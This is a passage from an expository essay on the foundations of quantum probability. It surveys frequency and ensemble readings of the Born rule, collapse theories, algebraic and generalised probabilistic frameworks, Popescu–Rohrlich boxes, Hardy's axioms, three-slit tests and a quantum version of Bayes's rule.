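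Using squares also has a physical justification. When the extra device splits a branch with squared amplitude 3/4 into three equal branches, the squares still add up to 3/4. The fourth power of the amplitude is 9/16 before the split, but the fourth powers add up to only 3/16 afterwards, so proportions based on them would change whenever a branch divided. This answers the objection that the counting rule is arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why Alice should expect to find herself in a typical part, a role Cournot's principle plays for ordinary frequencies.

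### Ensembles and endless repetition

If quantum theory describes collections of systems, frequentists can interpret its probabilities as frequencies without needing extra worlds. Leslie Ballentine argued in 1970 that a quantum state represents an ensemble, a conceptual collection of identically prepared systems. The 3/4 is then the share of photons in the ensemble that pass the filter, and the state of an individual photon doesn't have to change suddenly when someone detects it. Albert Einstein held a similar view.

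This reading fits laboratory practice, in which physicists test the Born rule by counting. But it has the same problems as other definitions of probability that rely on imaginary series of trials, and it assigns no probability to what the next photon will do. It also leaves open whether each photon has definite properties before measurement. Even if it does, the Kochen–Specker theorem rules out giving every quantity a fixed value that doesn't depend on which other quantities are measured with it.

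Several physicists, including James Hartle in 1968, tried to derive the Born rule from frequencies. Quantum theory represents the share of n photons that pass as a measurable quantity in its own right, with an operator Fₙ. If Ψₙ is the state vector of n photons, each polarised at 30 degrees, one can prove that

‖FₙΨₙ − (3/4)Ψₙ‖² = (3/4 × 1/4)/n,

where the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The right-hand side tends to 0 as n grows. If it were exactly 0, Ψₙ would be a state in which the share is certain to be 3/4. The hope was that, for an infinite series, one could derive the Born rule from the much weaker assumption that a state with a definite value for some quantity always yields that value.

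Caves and Schack argued in 2005 that the derivation fails. One difficulty is that, for finite n, Ψₙ also contains sequences with very different shares, including one in which no photon passes. Ignoring these sequences because their combined amplitude is small assumes a link between amplitude and probability.

The answer depends on how amplitudes are linked to probabilities. Under the Born rule, sequences in which about 75 percent of the photons pass have nearly all the probability. If probabilities were instead proportional to the fourth powers of the amplitudes, sequences in which about 90 percent pass would have nearly all of it. An infinite series doesn't help, because a limiting frequency implies nothing about any finite run. The argument therefore has the same gap as attempts to define probability by the law of large numbers.

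### Irreducible chance

The remaining option is that the photon has a 3/4 chance of passing, regardless of what anyone believes or how many other photons there are. This is a propensity, or a chance in Lewis's sense, and it applies naturally to a single photon or radium atom.

Some theories write such chances into the laws of physics. In 1986, GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that every particle's quantum state has a small chance of collapsing around one location. A given particle would collapse about once in 300 million years. An object with 10²³ particles would undergo about ten million collapses a second, which would explain why nobody sees a table in two places at once. The probability of a collapse around a given location almost exactly follows the squared amplitude there, so the theory gives nearly the same frequencies as the Born rule.

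The collapse law doesn't settle what a chance is, since propensity theorists and followers of Lewis can both accept it. But the collapses should produce slight heating and faint radiation that standard quantum theory doesn't predict. Experimenters have looked for both effects and ruled out some versions of the theory.

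## Wider formalisms that contain both classical and quantum probability

Physicists calculate quantum probabilities with density operators and projections rather than subsets of a set Ω, however they interpret those probabilities. Several proposed mathematical structures include both ordinary probability spaces and quantum systems as special cases, and some also allow systems that are neither classical nor quantum.

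### Starting from quantities

Kolmogorov began with outcomes and events, then defined a quantity, such as the winnings from a bet, as a function of the outcome. Algebraic probability begins with the quantities and their expected values. Falcó and Matthies compare this approach with that of the Bernoullis, who calculated with random quantities much as they did with numbers.

The theory uses an algebra, which is a collection of quantities that one can add and multiply, and a state φ, which gives each quantity an expected value. Here the quantities are matrices, including the identity matrix 1. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, φ(1) = 1, and φ(A\*A) is never negative, where A\* is A with its rows and columns swapped and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. An event is a matrix E for which E = E\* = E², and its probability is φ(E).

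The finite axioms follow. Since E = E\*E, no event has a negative probability. The certain event is the matrix 1, which has probability 1. Two events E and F are mutually exclusive if EF = 0. The event "E or F" is then E + F, so their probabilities add.

A diagonal 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, 0) and (0, b) can represent a bet that pays a if a coin lands heads and b if it lands tails. The algebra of these matrices has only four events, "heads", "tails", the certain event and the impossible one, and choosing a state means choosing the probability of heads. Maassen proves that every finite-dimensional algebra whose quantities all commute is an ordinary probability space in the same way. Some choice of coordinates makes all the matrices diagonal at once, and the positions on the diagonal serve as outcomes.

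Now allow all 2 × 2 matrices. Let X have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and let Z have rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Then XZ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), while ZX has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Since XZ and ZX differ, no choice of coordinates makes both X and Z diagonal. Besides the certain and impossible events, there is now one event for each point on a sphere, which is the result "up" when an electron's spin is measured in that direction. Each pair of opposite points behaves like the two sides of a coin. Half the trace is a state that gives each event on the sphere probability 1/2, and Maassen calls it the quantum analogue of a fair coin. Algebras of block-diagonal matrices cover the cases in between, such as an electron together with a classical record of an earlier result.

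The definition of a state assumes more than Kolmogorov's axioms do, because it requires the expected value of X + Z to equal the sum of the expected values of X and Z, even though nobody can measure X and Z together. In three or more dimensions, this requirement follows from additivity within each context, by Gleason's theorem. In two dimensions it is an extra assumption, so the definition itself excludes the fourth-power rule.

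The algebraic approach is needed only if one wants a single state to cover every measurement without including the choice of measurement among the outcomes. Accardi believes that experiments force this generalisation, and writes of mathematics that "all branches can be made non-commutative, but probability must". That is too strong, since Szabó represents the same results in a Kolmogorov space by choosing the measurement settings with coin tosses.

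### Overlapping tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes test spaces, which don't presuppose matrices. A test is a set of mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur, and different tests may share outcomes. A state gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, which is the same in every test that contains the outcome, and the numbers in each test sum to 1. In Kolmogorov's theory, the tests are the ways of dividing Ω into countably many events. In quantum theory, they are the complete sets of perpendicular state vectors.

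Three tests, {a, x, b}, {b, y, c} and {c, z, a}, have a state that fits neither classical nor quantum probability. The state assigns 1/2 to each of a, b and c, and 0 to x, y and z, so the values in every test sum to 1. But any two of a, b and c exclude each other, so in a single probability space their total could not exceed 1, and here it is 3/2. Quantum theory doesn't allow this state either, because three projections that are perpendicular in pairs always belong to a common measurement. According to the encyclopedia entry, nobody has given an entirely compelling reason why all reasonable physical models should have this property.

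### The shapes of state spaces

*Generalised Probabilistic Theories* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework that starts from tables of data. For each way of preparing a system, an experimenter lists the probabilities of the results of every measurement. This list is the system's state, which can be plotted as a point, and the set of these points is the state space. The experimenter can also prepare the average of two states by tossing a coin to choose between their preparations, so the state space must contain the whole line segment between any two of its points. *Quantum theory as a principle theory* (2017) notes that any closed and bounded shape with this property is in principle a valid state space. States that aren't mixtures of others are called pure.

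For a coin, the state space is a line segment from certain tails to certain heads. For three outcomes it is a triangle, and for more outcomes it is a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. Each point in a simplex can be written as a mixture of the corners in exactly one way, and only classical systems have this property. The state space of an electron's spin is a ball, with the average results along the x, y and z axes as coordinates. The centre of the ball is an equal mixture of "up" and "down", but also of "right" and "left".

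A gbit, or generalised bit, is a hypothetical system with two possible measurements, each with results +1 and −1. Any pair of averages is allowed, so the state space is a square. With three measurements, it becomes a cube. *Generalized Probability Theories* (2014) points out that in the square, the result +1 on the first measurement is certain at two different corners, whereas the result "up" for an electron is certain in only one state.

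Two ordinary coins under cups can imitate a gbit if the rules permit looking at only one of them. An observer then can't distinguish an equal mixture of "both heads" and "both tails" from an equal mixture of "heads, tails" and "tails, heads". Wen and colleagues use such coins to show that restricting what people can learn may make a classical system look non-classical. A square state space therefore doesn't rule out fixed values. Bell's model of a single electron showed that a ball-shaped state space doesn't rule them out either.

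### Boxes beyond quantum theory

Pairs of gbits can be correlated in ways that covered coins cannot. An example is Popescu and Rohrlich's pair of boxes, whose lights have the same colour unless both switches are on. The boxes have a CHSH value of 4, above the quantum limit of about 2.83, but don't allow signalling. In *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory*, Popescu and Rohrlich asked whether the ban on faster-than-light signals explains why quantum correlations aren't stronger, and the boxes show that it doesn't.

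Boris Tsirelson found the quantum limit in 1980. He proved that quantum correlations always equal the inner products of arrows of length 1 (the cosines of the angles between them). Call Alice's arrows a and a′ and Bob's b and b′. Then

S = a·(b + b′) + a′·(b − b′),

which is at most the length of b + b′ plus the length of b − b′. The squares of these two lengths always sum to 4, so the lengths add up to at most √2 + √2 = 2√2.

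If a pair of boxes follows the rule about colours with probability w and otherwise lights up at random, its CHSH value is 4w. A joint distribution can reproduce the results if w is at most 1/2, and quantum systems can reproduce them if w is at most about 0.71. Quantum theory therefore allows some correlations that a joint distribution cannot reproduce, but not all the correlations that are possible without signalling.

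The larger state space allows fewer reversible changes. A reversible change must map the state space exactly onto itself, and a square allows only quarter turns and reflections, while a ball can rotate by any angle. As Wen and colleagues explain, reversible processes for several gbits can only relabel measurements and results or swap the systems. None of them can turn two independent boxes into a Popescu–Rohrlich pair.

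### Deriving quantum theory from axioms

In 2001, Lucien Hardy used this difference to derive the structure of quantum theory. He described a system with two numbers. N is the largest number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty, and K is the number of real numbers needed to specify a state. K is one more than the dimension of the state space because Hardy also let the total probability vary.

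| System | State space | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Line segment | 2 | 2 |
| Three classical outcomes | Triangle | 3 | 3 |
| Electron spin | Ball | 2 | 4 |
| Gbit with two measurements | Square | 2 | 3 |
| Gbit with three measurements | Cube | 2 | 4 |

Wen and colleagues present a version with four axioms:

1. **Simplicity:** N determines K, and K is as small as the other axioms allow.
2. **Subspaces:** a system restricted to M distinguishable states behaves like a system with N = M.
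3. **Composite systems:** when two systems combine, their values of N multiply, and so do their values of K.
4. **Continuity:** a continuous reversible process connects any two pure states.

The second and third axioms imply that K = Nʳ for some whole number r. This excludes the square, because 3 isn't a whole-number power of 2. If r is 1, the state space is a simplex, and a reversible process can only swap its corners. Continuity excludes r = 1, so simplicity selects r = 2. For N = 2, the state space must be three-dimensional, and continuity makes it a ball rather than a cube. Deriving the theory for larger N takes much harder mathematics.

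The axiom about composite systems also helps explain why amplitudes are complex. If they were real, an electron's state would need K = 3, but a pair of electrons would need K = 10 instead of the 3 × 3 = 9 that the axiom requires. Accardi had complained that quantum logic offered no convincing reason to prefer complex numbers to real ones.

Giulio Chiribella, Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti published another derivation in 2011, based on six principles about information. The most distinctive is purification, which requires every mixed state to be the state of one part of a larger system in a pure state. For example, each electron of a singlet pair has the fair-coin state, although the pair is in a pure state. Classical coins don't satisfy purification, because when a pair of coins is in a pure state, each coin shows a definite face.

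These derivations largely answer Mackey's complaint that he had to assume Hilbert space. The simplicity axiom is the weakest part of Hardy's derivation, since it rejects r = 3 only for being larger than necessary. Both derivations also assume that measurement results have probabilities, so a frequentist and a QBist can accept them equally well.

### Three slits

Another way to place quantum theory among its alternatives is to ask how far it departs from additivity. Sorkin, in *Quantum Mechanics as Quantum Measure Theory*, starts with an experiment in which particles can pass through three slits, A, B and C. Write P(AB) for the probability that a particular detector fires when only A and B are open, and so on. The two-slit interference term is

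I₂ = P(AB) − P(A) − P(B),

and the third-order term is

I₃ = P(ABC) − P(AB) − P(AC) − P(BC) + P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

In quantum theory, I₂ is usually not 0, but I₃ always is. If the three slits contribute amplitudes a, b and c, then P(ABC) is the squared length of a + b + c, which has a term for each slit and a term for each pair of slits. The term for slit A appears once in P(ABC), is subtracted with P(AB) and again with P(AC), and is added back with P(A). The interference term for A and B appears in P(ABC) and is subtracted with P(AB). The terms for the other slits and pairs cancel in the same way.

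The rules form a hierarchy. If I₂ is always 0, as for classical particles, so is I₃, and if I₃ is always 0, so are the corresponding terms for four or more slits. *Third-order interference and a principle of 'quantumness'* (2011) proposes that having second-order but not third-order interference distinguishes quantum theory. In the framework of *Super quantum probabilities and three-slit experiments* (2013), Popescu–Rohrlich boxes require third-order interference.

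Sorkin suggested using three slits to test quantum theory. If probabilities were the fourth powers of amplitudes, three slits with amplitude 1/3 each would give

I₃ = 1 − 3 × 16/81 + 3 × 1/81 = 4/9.

In 2010, Urbasi Sinha and colleagues tested for third-order interference with photons and found that any such term was less than a hundredth of the expected two-path interference. *Interference in Quantum Mechanics* likewise reports that three-slit photon experiments agree with the Born rule.

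A more precise experiment should find a small third-order term, not exactly 0. *Violation of no signaling in higher order quantum measure theories* (2013) points out that standard quantum theory itself predicts such a term from non-classical paths, such as those that wind through more than one slit. These paths make the amplitude with two slits open slightly different from the sum of the single-slit amplitudes. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that genuine higher-order interference would allow faster-than-light signals.

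Sorkin holds that a particle takes exactly one path, and he assigns a "quantum measure" to sets of possible histories. In the interferometer with two open paths, the histories that reach D2 by the upper path have measure 1/4, and so do those that reach it by the lower path, but the two sets together have measure 0. These measures can't be frequencies, because a combined set of histories can't occur less often than either set within it, so Sorkin gives up the frequency interpretation. He relies instead on a relative of Cournot's principle, that histories in a set of very small measure practically never happen. Applied without restriction, this principle gives conflicting predictions, because it rules out the particle reaching D2 but doesn't rule out either path there. Sorkin therefore restricts it to cases where events in distant regions are correlated.

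### Measures that don't add

*Non-additive measures for quantum probability?* (Carcassi and Aidala, 2025) also assigns numbers to sets whose members no single measurement can tell apart. For a system in a mixed state, the measure of a set of pure states is the largest fraction of the mixture that those states could supply. In the fair-coin state of an electron, "up" alone could supply 1/2 of the mixture, and so could "down" or "right". "Up" and "down" together could supply all of it, so their measures add. But "up" and "right" together could supply only about 0.59, because those two states overlap.

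In general, the measure of a combined set is at most the sum of the separate measures, as with Shafer and Vovk's upper prices. For perpendicular subspaces, it equals the sum. Carcassi and Aidala expect this to let them recover ordinary probability for each measurement. They have not yet found a suitable way to integrate with these measures, so they cannot calculate expected values.

### A quantum version of Bayes's theorem

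A wider theory of probability should also explain how to learn from evidence. *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle* (Bai, Buscemi and Scarani, 2024) starts from the idea that people should change their credences as little as the evidence allows.

For classical probabilities, this idea leads to Jeffrey's rule. If a glimpse of the bartender's coin raises the credence in heads on the first flip from 0.5 to 0.8, the smallest change multiplies the credences in heads–heads and heads–tails by 1.6, and those in tails–heads and tails–tails by 0.4. Many measures of the size of a change give the same answer.

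Quantum theory has no joint distribution for a system's state before and after a process. Bai and colleagues represent the process by a quantum state of two systems instead, and look for the reverse process whose state is most similar. They measure similarity by fidelity, which is 1 for identical states. In many cases, the best reverse process is one already known as the Petz map. For a prior state W and a measurement result P, the Petz map gives

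√W P √W / Tr(WP),

whereas Lüders's rule gives PWP / Tr(WP). If W and P commute, both reduce to the ratio formula. Otherwise they answer different questions, since Lüders's rule describes the system after the measurement, and the Petz map describes what to believe about it beforehand.

Suppose Alice is 90 percent confident that a source produced an electron in the state "up" and 10 percent confident that it produced "down". A horizontal measurement then gives "right". Under Lüders's rule, the electron's state is now "right", so a vertical measurement would give "up" with probability 0.5. The Petz map instead updates the state Alice assigns to the electron before the measurement. For that state, the probability of "up" stays at 0.9, but the probability of "right" rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

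Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the quantum rule isn't settled. If the evidence doesn't commute with what was expected from the prior, their solution generally differs from the Petz map. Even when they commute, other measures of change may lead to other rules. *Unifying quantum measurement constructions via a relative-entropy minimum change principle* (2026) replaces fidelity with relative entropy, another measure of how much two states differ. The choice of measure matters much less in classical probability.

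### Which of these is probability?

Algebraic probability, test spaces and general probabilistic theories keep Kolmogorov's requirements that probabilities are non-negative, sum to 1 over the results of a test, and add within that test. They drop the requirement that all events belong to a single Boolean algebra, which would contain "A and B" for every pair of events. The measures of Sorkin and of Carcassi and Aidala go further, because they also assign numbers to sets that cut across tests, and those numbers need not add.

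A defender of the axiomatic view could adopt the weaker requirements and call every state on a test space a probability. Falcó and Matthies favour a similarly broad usage, and regard the non-commutative theory as a theory of probability in its own right, not just a part of physics. The fact that nobody has found a Popescu–Rohrlich box would then not be an objection, since a loaded die that nobody has made also has a valid probability space. But the broad usage gives up much of what people normally do with probabilities, including the rule for overlapping events and an agreed way of conditioning.

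The alternative is to reserve the word "probability" for functions that satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms and treat a quantum state as a family of such functions, one for each measurement context, with a rule that connects them. This describes every experiment equally well. It also fits how physicists test the wider theories: they repeat one measurement at a time and count the results, and the relative frequencies satisfy Kolmogorov's finite axioms. The physics is then in the connecting rule, which Kolmogorov's axioms do not specify.
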